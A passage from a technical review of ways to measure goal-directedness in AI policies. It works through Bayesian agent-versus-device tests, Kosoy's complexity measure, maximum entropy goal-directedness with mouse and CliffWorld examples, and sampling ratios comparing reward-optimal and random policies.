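All T of the system's actions are right for the goal of being at A and wrong for the goal of being at B, so M_g is ½(0.95ᵀ + 0.05ᵀ). After two steps, only the table (stay, go) fits, so M_d is 1/4 from then on. The probability of "agent" is about 0.62 after four steps. It falls below one half at step 14 and reaches 0.42 after 20 steps and 0.01 after 100, although the system has done exactly what an agent with the goal of being at A should do. The probability falls because the agent hypothesis, even with the correct goal, gives each action a probability of only 0.95, while the correct table gives it a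 probability of 1.

The table below shows how the result changes with the assumptions about errors and weights.

| Assumptions | 4 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents err 5% of the time, tables never | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agents and tables both err 5% of the time | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Agents' error rate unknown, tables never err | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Error rates unknown for both | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
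| As in the first row, with twice the length penalty on goals | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

A prior over the agents' error rate doesn't by itself stop the probability of "agent" from declining. The likelihood now falls as 1/(T + 1), which is eventually much slower than 0.95ᵀ, but it starts lower because the observer initially gives weight to high error rates. The decline disappears when the agent and device hypotheses are treated alike. With the priors that Orseau and colleagues used in the gridworld, M_g is 1/(T + 1) and M_d is 1/(2T), and the probability of "agent" approaches 2/3.

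When there are only two actions, the uniform prior on the error rate lets the observer conclude that the system is probably an agent, but not which state it wants. An agent that wants to be at B and always chooses the wrong action behaves just like one that wants to be at A and always chooses the right one, so both goals get the same likelihood. Restricting the error rate to values below one half leaves the probability of "agent" unchanged, but gives "be at A" 31/32 of the weight among the goals after four steps. The problem matters less in the gridworld, because there are usually several ways to move wrongly.

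A penalty on description length gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. The original weights already follow this rule, since naming one of two goals takes one bit and filling in a table takes two. Doubling the penalty on goals cuts their weights from 1/2 to 1/4, so the odds of "agent" at every step are half what they were. A length penalty changes the odds only by a fixed factor, so it can't stop a decline caused by unequal error rates.

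For the other policies, the probability of "agent" can depend heavily on which states the observer sees. A system that follows (go, go) has a probability of "agent" below 0.01 after four steps, because half of its actions are wrong for either goal. The policy (stay, stay) is harder to classify when it starts in A, because it does exactly what (stay, go) would do there. The probability of "agent" is 0.45 after four steps. If the observer then restarts the system in B and watches it stay there for four more steps, the probability drops to about 0.00002.

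Watching a system in new situations can therefore provide far more evidence than watching it for longer. Suppose an observer starts the system once in each of ten states, all one step apart. If it chooses the first state every time, the ten steps favour "agent" over a full set of lookup tables by about 600 million to one, assuming the same 5% error rate for agents. Studies of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting, also rely on changing the situation.

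### Kosoy's complexity measure

Lookup tables are only one way to write down a device. A more general approach is to count the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, known as its Kolmogorov complexity and written K. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, built a measure of agency on this idea in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In the notation of Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, it is

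g(π) = sup_(u, M) [ min_π′ K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π:

E[u | π′, ξ_M] ≥ E[u | π, ξ_M]

An interpretation of the policy π is a pair (u, M), where u is a utility function and M is a universal computer that determines the agent's prior beliefs ξ_M about its environment. These beliefs follow the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and more weight to those with shorter programs. For each interpretation, we take the length in bits of the shortest program that does at least as well as π and subtract the number of bits needed to describe the interpretation. The policy's score is the largest difference over all interpretations. A policy scores highly if, under some interpretation with a short description, only long programs do as well as it does.

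A tailor-made utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does takes about as many bits to describe as π itself, so the difference is about zero. Xu and Rivera similarly expect random policies to score near zero, because a long list of random actions needs a long program and so does any goal that calls for those actions. Kosoy conjectures a version of this claim.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly under the Solomonoff prior, is at the other extreme. Its score is infinite because no computable policy can do as well. A computable policy π scores at most its own complexity K(π), up to a constant, because π is always one of the candidates in the minimum.

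Some powerful planners may score low. A commenter on Kosoy's agenda considered a program that approximates AIXI by brute force. Its code is short, and a few more characters can specify an enormous amount of search. The program might pursue its goal extremely well, but its score would be small because a short program could match it. The commenter said the argument wasn't a proof. Kosoy replied that this was an important point, and that a realistic version of the measure would have to count computing time as well as program length.

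Nobody can calculate the score exactly. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every behaviour, because that would require determining which shorter programs eventually halt. The formula also requires a search over all utility functions and universal computers. Even checking whether one policy does as well as another is impossible in general, because expected utility here depends on the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable, as a reply in the discussion of Kosoy's agenda points out. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024) cites this difficulty and proposes the sampling ratio as a simpler related measure, which uses random draws of rewards and policies instead of program lengths.

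### Choosing the device class

The method of Orseau and colleagues requires its user to decide in advance what a good mechanical explanation looks like. In the gridworld, the devices had information about only one cell ahead while the agents had a complete map, which favored the agent hypothesis whenever the triangle took a planned route. But giving the devices more information wouldn't necessarily improve their predictions. A table with a separate entry for every position would assign each move a probability of 1/4 until the triangle returned to a cell, so it would do no better than chance on a path that never revisited one.

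Orseau and colleagues discuss allowing every possible program as a device, which seems to avoid the choice but limits the odds of "agent". One of those programs is a planner that takes a goal as input, so any agent is also a device, with a description longer by the length of the planner. If the planner takes 20 bits to describe, the odds of "agent" can never exceed about a million to one, however long the observer watches. The tailor-made reward similarly limits the odds of "device" for deterministic devices, apart from the probability that the agent hypothesis loses while the observer learns that the agent makes no errors. Both limits depend on the programming language.

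Orseau and colleagues suggest a "speed prior", which also penalises devices for computing time, so that a device that plans no longer has a low penalty. But the agent hypothesis has no such penalty for planning, since the observer solves the Bellman equation, and now everything may look like an agent. They propose offsetting this with a heavier penalty on goals, for example 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. The observer again chooses the size of the correction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses uniformly random choice, instead of a class of devices, as the rival explanation.

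Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and suggest priors that reflect the observer's knowledge and computing power. That seems reasonable if the question is how best to predict a system, but two observers can then disagree without either having made a mistake. They also have to agree on what the system is, because the calculation starts from a known list of inputs and outputs. For a thermostat, the output could be the position of a switch or the temperature of the room.

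## Scoring how well a goal predicts a policy

If chance is the rival explanation, there is no need to choose a class of devices, because there is only one way to guess uniformly. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is roughly how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy optimises a utility function than by guessing at random. The utility function is like a reward function without discounting. It assigns a number to each step, and the agent's utility is the sum of these numbers over a fixed number of steps.

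A precise score requires specifying what a goal predicts about an agent that makes mistakes. Orseau and colleagues gave their agents a single error rate, so a disastrous mistake was as likely as a harmless one. MEG instead uses the principle of maximum entropy, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes as choosing the most uncertain distribution among those that fit the data. The entropy of a choice with probabilities p is −Σ p ln p, which is 0 if the outcome is certain and ln k if k options are equally likely.

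For each attainable level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it. This policy represents an agent that is exactly that good at pursuing the goal and has no other preferences. They then find which of these policies best predicts the observed actions, and subtract the score of uniform guessing from that policy's score.

### The mouse and the cheese

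The paper's running example is a mouse in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees which side it is on, then moves left or right. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives an expected utility of 0.6. A mouse that always gets cheese on the left but gets it only 60% of the time on the right has the same expected utility. The goal's model is the most random policy with this expected utility, which moves towards the cheese 80% of the time on each side. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Uniform guessing gives ln ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69)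 = 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A score of 0.69 means that the evidence from each move favours the goal over chance by a factor of two, while a score of 0.19 corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model that minimises utility predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can give a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance. The unsigned version seems reasonable for detecting goals, since a mouse that reliably avoids cheese probably has some goal, but a high score "with respect to cheese" doesn't mean that the mouse wants cheese.

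### Policies with many decisions

For a policy π that makes several decisions, the definition is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σₜ (ln π′(aₜ | sₜ) − ln 1/|A|)], over all π′ in Π_U

Here Π_U is the set of the most random policies, |A| is the number of actions, and E_π is the average over trajectories produced by following π. Randomness now means causal entropy, which is the entropy of the agent's choice given its current state, summed over time steps. Gleave and Toyer explain that the ordinary entropy of whole trajectories would be the wrong measure when transitions are random, because it also counts the environment's randomness. Maximising it would therefore favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

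In an MDP, the most random policies have a simple form. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ_β(s, a)), where

Q_β(s, a) = E[U + (1/β) ln Σₐ′ exp(βQ_β(s′, a′))]

This is a softened Bellman equation, in which the logarithm of the sum replaces the value of the best next action and approaches it as β grows. MacDermott and colleagues call β the rationality parameter. It acts as an inverse temperature, so an agent with a higher β makes fewer mistakes. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and at large negative values it almost always takes the worst action. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, β is ln 2.

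Finding the best model therefore means searching over one number, β. The algorithm starts with some β, computes Q_β backwards from the last step, and compares the average utility of the resulting model with that of the observed policy. If the observed policy does better, the algorithm raises β, and if it does worse, it lowers β. This is gradient ascent, because the slope of the prediction score is the difference between the two utilities. The score is concave in β, so the search can't get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. For an optimal policy, the best β is usually infinite, so the algorithm approaches the correct score without reaching it.

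When the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent. The algorithm now adjusts the network's weights as well as β. In effect, it raises the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than the model does and lowers the utility of states that the policy visits less often. The score is generally not a concave function of the weights, so the search may stop at a goal that isn't the best one, and its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

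### Properties of the score

Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. The standard inverse reinforcement learning method, on which MEG builds, lacks this property when used with a known utility function and β fixed at 1. Doubling the utilities then improves the predictive score of the mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, although the mouse hasn't changed. For the mouse that is right 80% of the time, doubling the utilities lowers the score from 0.17 above chance to 0.13 below it. MEG avoids this problem because it halves β when the utilities double.

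The score is never negative, because uniform guessing is one of the models. It can't exceed ln |A| per decision, and a policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Larger problems therefore allow larger scores, which makes scores hard to compare between environments. The score also depends on how an observer describes the actions. If the mouse had two equivalent ways of moving left and one way of moving right, a mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.75 instead of 0.69.

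For a known utility function, the definition has a consequence that is easy to miss. At the best β, the model and the observed policy have the same expected utility, and a short calculation shows that the score over n decisions is

MEG_U(π) = n ln |A| − H(u)

where u is the policy's expected utility and H(u) is the entropy of the most random policy with that utility. The policy enters the formula only through u. The mouse that always gets the cheese on the left and gets it 60% of the time on the right therefore also scores 0.19. The score is zero exactly when a policy does as well as chance, and it rises as performance moves away from chance in either direction.

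Gleave and Toyer show that when only the agent's choices are random, a model of this kind gives each action sequence a probability that grows exponentially with its total utility. As β goes to infinity, all the probability becomes spread evenly over the optimal sequences. An optimal policy's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of possible sequences to optimal ones. With ten two-way decisions and four optimal sequences, the score is ln(1024/4), or about 5.5.

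So for a fixed goal and environment, MEG ranks all policies that do better than chance by their performance. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object to this, although one of them also worked on MEG. They argue that task performance says more about capability than about goal-directedness, which they define as the willingness to use one's capabilities for a goal. Their alternative is

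GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random])

where R is the return on the task and R_best is the return of the best policy available to an agent with the same capabilities. Suppose the mouse is right only 80% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell. Its GD is 1, because it does as well as it can, while a mouse with a perfect nose and the same record gets 0.6. Both have a MEG of 0.19. GD is also negative for policies that do worse than chance.

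This approach requires measuring the capabilities separately. Everitt and colleagues did this for language models that had to build towers from blocks and could take only noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. They tested the models on subtasks, such as estimating one block's height, and used the results to simulate how well each model could do on the whole task. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 did worse than their simulated performance, often because they took too few measurements.

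The problem also appears in gridworlds. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a marked square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. It chose optimal moves less often as the grids became larger and more cluttered, although its instructions stayed the same. A lower score on a harder grid would be weak evidence that the model was less goal-directed there.

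### Goals that an agent cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero if the agent's decisions have no effect on the variables that determine utility. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this idea with two variants of the mouse example. In one there is no cheese, so all strategies are equally good and a random walk looks the same as a search for cheese. They grant that the theorem gives a score of zero here, but object that all behaviour is then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but does little to weaken the measure, because a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence about that goal.

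The other variant replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem covers this case, since the mouse's choices do lead to different states. But the score follows from the definition alone. If all policies have the same expected utility, the most random of them picks actions uniformly, so it predicts no better than uniform chance and the score is zero. This would change if utility also depended on how soon the mouse fell in.

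Another theorem concerns instrumental goals, things that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. Suppose the decisions can affect a later outcome T only through some intermediate variables S. Then the policy scores at least as high with respect to S as with respect to T, if the observer allows every utility function of each. The proof takes any utility function for T and gives each value of S the utility that it leads to on average:

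U_S(s) = Σₜ P(t | s) U_T(t)

Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the same models are available for S as for T. MacDermott and colleagues call these intermediate aims pseudo-terminal goals and conclude that an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed with respect to tomorrow.

This is useful because an observer doesn't have to wait until next week. The converse fails, because an agent with a high score for tomorrow's state may care about that state for its own sake or about almost anything that depends on it. The theorem also requires every path from the decisions to T to pass through S. With an ordinary instrumental goal, the agent may want different values of S in different circumstances, and then it may not seem to have a goal regarding S.

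### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right, and a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The reward is 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They computed MEG for this known reward and for the best utility function they could find using a small neural network with only the state as input.

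In one experiment, they extended the goal region to as many as four squares and measured optimal policies for each version.

| Squares in the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

For comparison, 27 decisions that each had a single best move out of four would score 37.4. MacDermott and colleagues say that the known-utility score decreased as the task became easier, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. The score did fall from one goal square to three, but it rose again at four, which they don't discuss. The definition allows such a rise. Extra goal squares create new ways to succeed, but if they are closer to the agent they also make some previously optimal routes too slow, so the number of optimal policies can fall.

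The unknown-utility score hardly changed. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves better than the real reward does. This is an example of what Rajcic and Søgaard call the problem of granularity. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or claim it for later. MEG uses the best-fitting goal, which tends to be the narrowest one that the policy satisfies. An agent trained to reach any of four squares therefore appears to want only the closest ones, and its behaviour in this grid alone is not enough to tell which goal it has.

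With one goal square, the search found an average score of 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the known reward. That reward is a function of the state, as the network is, so if the network can represent it, the true maximum is at least 37.8. The search therefore missed at least one better goal, the programmers' own reward. The shortfall is easy to spot in a problem with 40 squares, but in a larger environment with an unknown reward, an observer would have nothing to compare the result with.

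The other experiment used policies that take the best action except when they move at random, which they do with probability ε.

| Probability of a random action | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

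Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, but the known-utility score has already fallen surprisingly far at 10%. The policy still takes the best action at least nine times out of ten, but it scores 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy. This is probably because the score depends only on expected utility, and random moves near a cliff greatly reduce it. An agent could lose the same amount of utility by avoiding mistakes at the edge and moving much more randomly everywhere else. Because that agent is more random overall, its behaviour is what the goal predicts, and this prediction fits the observed moves badly.

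The unknown-utility score fell by only about a quarter, from 34.3 to 26.1, which is close to the loss that the randomness alone would cause. With four possible moves, acting at random 10% of the time lowers the highest possible score per decision from 1.39 to 1.04. The network could presumably find a utility function under which the policy's mistakes reduce utility less. An observer who has the right goal but the wrong model of how the agent errs may therefore find almost no evidence of the goal.

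The known-utility score also rises slightly between 80% and 90%. The numbers are tiny, so the algorithm's imprecision may explain the rise. The policy may also have done worse than chance by 90%, which would raise the unsigned score. If an agent moves at random 90% of the time, spending the other 10% heading for a square beside a cliff could well be worse than always moving at random.

### The two-state example

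In the two-state example, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose the agent makes ten decisions and utility depends only on which state each decision leads to. Every utility function of this kind is either constant or a rescaled version of "1 in A, 0 in B". Because rescaling, even by a negative number, doesn't affect MEG, one calculation covers all of them.

Either state is always one move away, so the most random policy at a given level of utility moves into A with the same probability at every step. If the observed policy spends a fraction f of the ten steps in A on average, the best choice for this probability is f. The score is then

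MEG = 10 [ln 2 + f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)]

This is 6.93 if f is 0 or 1, and zero if f is one half.

| Policy | Always starts in A | Starts in A 90% of the time | Starts split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, go) | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| (go, stay) | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| (stay, stay) | 6.93 | 3.68 | 0 |
| (go, go) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 6.93 favours the goal over chance by 1,024 to one. The policies (stay, go) and (go, stay) get this score from any starting state, because every action under a given policy takes the agent to the same state.

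The policy (stay, stay) scores either the maximum or zero, depending on where the experimenter starts the agent. As in the Bayesian test, it behaves like (stay, go) if the agent always starts in A. If the agent starts in each state equally often, it spends half its time in each, as an agent moving at random would. Wentworth and Lorell's final-state test rejects this policy because the test covers every state, including states the agent never visits.

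The policy (go, go) is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero over any even number of decisions because MEG counts only predictability that a permitted goal accounts for. With an odd number of decisions and a fixed start, the agent visits one state more often than the other and gets a small score, such as 0.17 for three decisions. For a single decision from A, the policy gets the full 0.69, because an agent that wanted to be in B would also go there.

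### Choosing the variables and the starting states

The zeros in the table depend on what the utility function may depend on besides the current state. If it may also depend on the time, a function that rewards being in B after odd steps and in A after even ones makes (go, go) the only optimal policy from A, with a score of 6.93. If it may depend on the starting state, a function that rewards the agent for being where it started gives (stay, stay) the maximum score even when the starts are evenly split.

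MacDermott and colleagues leave this to the observer, who names a set of target variables and then considers every utility function of them. They warn that the result depends heavily on this choice. If the targets include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because a utility function can be tailor-made to reward those actions. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. But leaving out too many variables hides real goals. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero with respect to cheese and 0.69 with respect to its own position. An agent that follows instructions may show no goal unless the targets include the instruction.

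MEG uses the best-fitting goal and doesn't penalize complicated utility functions, whereas Orseau and colleagues average over goals. With a flexible class of utility functions, MEG's unknown-utility score therefore overstates the evidence for a goal, just as any model looks better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

Real agents' errors may also point to goals that the observer left out. One of Arghal and colleagues' mazes contained a key but no door. The language model reached its target in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. If the only permitted goal is reaching the target, MEG scores these moves the same as any other mistakes that lose as much utility. A class of utility functions that included the key could account for them.

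Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective quantity and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and say that a system may have goals even when that evidence is lacking. This subjectivity seems tolerable in small MDPs, because the observer can list the variables and report a score for each choice. It is more worrying when a developer wants to know whether a system has a goal that nobody has thought of.

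The starting states matter for a similar reason. MEG averages over the situations the policy reaches, so two policies that differ only in their first action can end up in different parts of the environment and receive very different scores. A goal may also predict behaviour well in one set of situations and fail in another. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under causal interventions might separate real goals from goals that only happen to fit the behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

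An observer who has only recordings can estimate how well a given model predicts the recorded actions, but can't construct the model, because that requires running other policies in the environment and measuring their utility. This is easy in a simulated grid and much harder for a system that deals with people or other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, the right response depends on whether the other mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. MEG's models assume that only one agent is making decisions, and methods that solve for several agents at once need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

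Even with one agent, each adjustment of β or of the network's weights requires a new pass through the softened Bellman equation. MacDermott and colleagues ran CliffWorld on a laptop, but they expect the calculation may be intractable in environments with many dimensions. Estimating the Q-values and utilities from samples would require less computation, but would make the lower bound approximate.

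## Comparing policies optimal for random rewards with random policies

MEG finds the single goal that best fits a policy, but a flexible enough class of goals will often contain one that fits well by accident. Another option is to draw goals at random and measure how often the policy is the best way to pursue them. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, which Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto published in March 2024, turned this idea into a score, and Xu and Rivera developed it further in a paper that October.

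### Three ways to draw a policy

The score compares different methods of generating a policy in an MDP that has no reward function of its own:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS): pick an action at random in every state.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS): draw every reward independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, then take an optimal policy for these rewards, picking at random if there are several.
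- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS): do the same, but with rewards on only some of the transitions or states and zero or nearly zero everywhere else.

The sampling ratio of a policy π is its probability under URS divided by its probability under UPS:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

A ratio of 5 means that solving for a random reward is five times as likely to produce the policy as picking actions at random. UPS gives every deterministic policy the same probability, so G is P(π | URS) multiplied by the number of policies. G therefore averages 1 over all the policies in an environment. Some policies can score above 1 only if others score below it, so the ratio can be used to rank policies within an environment but not to show that one environment contains more goal-directed policies than another.

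Xu, Ngo and Soto call this ratio "coherence", while Xu and Rivera call it "goal-directedness". *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), a follow-up to the first post, calls a policy goal-directed if it looks like policies optimal for some reward function, and coherent if it looks like policies optimal for a sparse one. "Goal-directedness" seems the better name for the ratio, which is a matter of degree and does not measure self-contradiction as such.

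USS is a substitute for a preference for simple goals, because specifying rewards for a few transitions takes less information than specifying them for all. An agent with sparse rewards also has to plan several steps ahead. In the version for small MDPs, one draws a number k between 1 and N, the number of state-action pairs, and then gives rewards to k of those pairs. On average about half of the transitions have a reward, so the rewards are only mildly sparse. USS can replace URS in the ratio, or one can compare the two to see whether a policy suits sparse rewards in particular.

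Xu, Ngo and Soto warn against giving only one transition a reward. They write that if the agent can get from any state to any other, most policies are not optimal for any reward that sparse, so many would score 0. This is true only when the reward is positive, because an optimal agent must then take a shortest route to it from every state. Half of the draws are negative, and the agent can avoid one bad transition by taking any other action in that state. With four actions per state, three quarters of all policies avoid it. Every transition is equally likely to be the bad one, so the negative draws favour no policy over another, and no policy's ratio can fall below one half.

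### The ratio in two and three states

In the two-state example, suppose that the agent receives a reward whenever it arrives in a state, including when it stays there, and that the rewards for A and B are independent draws from the same uniform distribution. The agent can reach either state in one step, so it should always choose the one with the higher reward, whatever the discount rate. If that is A, the optimal policy is (stay, go), and if it is B, the optimal policy is (go, stay). Each of these two policies is optimal with probability 1/2, whereas UPS gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4.

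| Policy | Probability under URS | Probability under UPS | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, go) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| (go, stay) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| (stay, stay) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| (go, go) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Wentworth and Lorell's final-state test agrees with the URS/UPS ratio on which policies pass here, but they disagree in larger environments. With ten states that are all one step apart, a policy that leaves only one of them passes the final-state test. Its ratio is 0, because an agent that collects rewards at every step should leave any state that isn't the best one. Only the ten policies that go to the same state from every state have a positive ratio. URS produces each of them with probability one in ten and UPS with probability one in ten billion, so their ratio is a billion.

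In these examples, every policy scores either 0 or the maximum. Intermediate scores appear when some states are further apart than others. For example, in a corridor of three states, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state. It has two choices at each end and three in the middle, so there are 12 policies. With γ at 0.9 and the same kind of rewards, the ratios are as follows.

| Policy | Probability under URS | G |
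|---|---|---|
| Heads for the middle from everywhere | 0.333 | 4 |
| Heads for the left end from everywhere | 0.317 | 3.8 |
| Heads for the right end from everywhere | 0.317 | 3.8 |
| Stays at both ends, moves left from the middle | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| Stays at both ends, moves right from the middle | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| Any of the other seven | 0 | 0 |

The two policies with a ratio of 0.2 are optimal when the two ends are almost equally good and the middle is so bad that an agent at the worse end does better to stay there than to cross. Such rewards are rare, so someone who saw one of these policies should suspect that it is random. A less patient agent has more reason to stay where it is, and at γ = 0.5 the ratio rises to 1.

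The ratio is closely related to the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues. If the devices are all possible lookup tables, weighted equally, and the agents are perfect optimisers of random rewards, then G is the odds of "agent" against "device". Odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 2/3, the value at which the Bayesian test also settled for (stay, go) once it treated agents' and devices' errors alike. Xu and Rivera describe UPS as a rough approximation to a mixture of devices and concede that the mixture seems more elegant. The Bayesian test uses only the observed actions, while the ratio uses the policy's action in every state. The score of (stay, stay) therefore doesn't depend on where the agent starts, unlike its score under MEG, but the tester needs access to the whole policy.

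### Why direct estimation fails

We can estimate P(π | URS) by drawing many reward functions, solving the MDP for each and counting how often π is the solution. This works in the corridor but becomes impractical in larger MDPs. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, and a policy with a ratio of 100 would appear only about once in 10,000 draws. Most policies would never appear, so their estimated score would be 0 whatever their true score.

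One also cannot assume that a few representative reward functions have the same optimal policies as their neighbours. In Xu and Rivera's example, an agent travels from A through B to a large reward at C, and has two equally good paths from A to B. Adding a tiny bonus to one path makes half of the optimal policies suboptimal.

Ng and Russell's inequalities describe exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. These rewards form a region in the space of all possible rewards, and unless several policies are optimal at once, P(π | URS) is that region's share of the total volume. With a reward for each of 40 transitions, the space has 40 dimensions. A typical policy's region may be less than a millionth of the space, so measuring it by random sampling takes a very large number of points.

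### Turning the ratio into a classification problem

Xu, Ngo and Soto avoid this by estimating the reverse probability. Suppose that someone flips a fair coin, draws a policy with URS if it lands heads and with UPS if it lands tails, and shows us only the policy. Let p be the probability that the coin landed heads. By Bayes' rule,

p = ½ P(π | URS) / [½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS)]

The halves cancel. Dividing the top and bottom by P(π | UPS) gives p = G/(G + 1), and therefore

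G(π) = p / (1 − p)

An estimate of p is therefore enough to calculate G. To estimate p, one generates equal numbers of URS and UPS policies, labels each with its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the labels. A policy with an estimated p of 0.5 has a ratio of 1, and one with an estimated p of 0.8 has a ratio of 4. In the two-state example, the best possible classifier would give (stay, go) a probability of 2/3. Even this classifier would be only 75% accurate across all the policies, because half of the random policies happen to be optimal for some reward function.

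The method works only if the classifier generalises using features that policies share, because most of the policies it has to score won't be in its training data. If it receives only a summary of each policy, such as the number of states in which the agent stays put, it can at best estimate the average G of all random policies with the same summary. Two policies with the same summary get the same score, even if one is optimal for many rewards and the other for none.

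Some classifiers can't learn the ratio even when they have the complete policy. Logistic regression, the simplest standard method, converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. In the two-state example, a policy is optimal if the agent stays in exactly one of the two states. No weighted sum of "stays in A" and "stays in B" can express this rule, because staying in A suggests an optimal policy only if the agent leaves B. Logistic regression on the two actions would give all four policies a probability of 0.5, and so a ratio of 1. A neural network with an intermediate layer could easily learn the rule.

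### Imperfect agents and better baselines

The ratio defined so far counts only exactly optimal policies, but real agents are never exactly optimal for any interesting reward. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore suggest also drawing a percentage m, with a bias towards high values, and then a policy that earns m% of the best possible reward. One could get such a policy by stopping the solver early. Xu and Rivera instead draw an error level ε. They describe the resulting policy both as having an expected reward within ε of the optimum and as ε-greedy, meaning that it occasionally acts at random. These aren't equivalent, because an ε-greedy agent also errs where mistakes lose a lot of reward, as in CliffWorld.

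In the two-state example, we can allow for errors by solving for a random reward and then reversing the chosen action in each state with probability 0.1. The ratio for each of (stay, go) and (go, stay) then falls from 2 to 1.64. The ratio for each of (stay, stay) and (go, go) rises from 0 to 0.36, because a single mistake turns an optimal policy into one of these. The size of these changes depends only on how often we assume agents make mistakes.

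Another problem arises when the two kinds of policy are too easy to tell apart. The classifier's output p then clusters near 0 and 1, where a small change in p can change the ratio p/(1 − p) by a large factor. For example, the ratio is 999 when p is 0.999 and 9,999 when p is 0.9999. With ten states all one step apart, the correct p for a policy that always heads for the same target is a billionth below 1, and no classifier trained on a few thousand examples could be that precise.

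The proposed remedy is to go in smaller steps:

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

One classifier compares USS with URS, another compares URS with UPS, and multiplying their ratios gives the ratio between USS and UPS. This helps if URS lies between the other two. In these experiments, policies from USS and URS looked much the same, so nearly all of the difference between USS and UPS remained in the second comparison.

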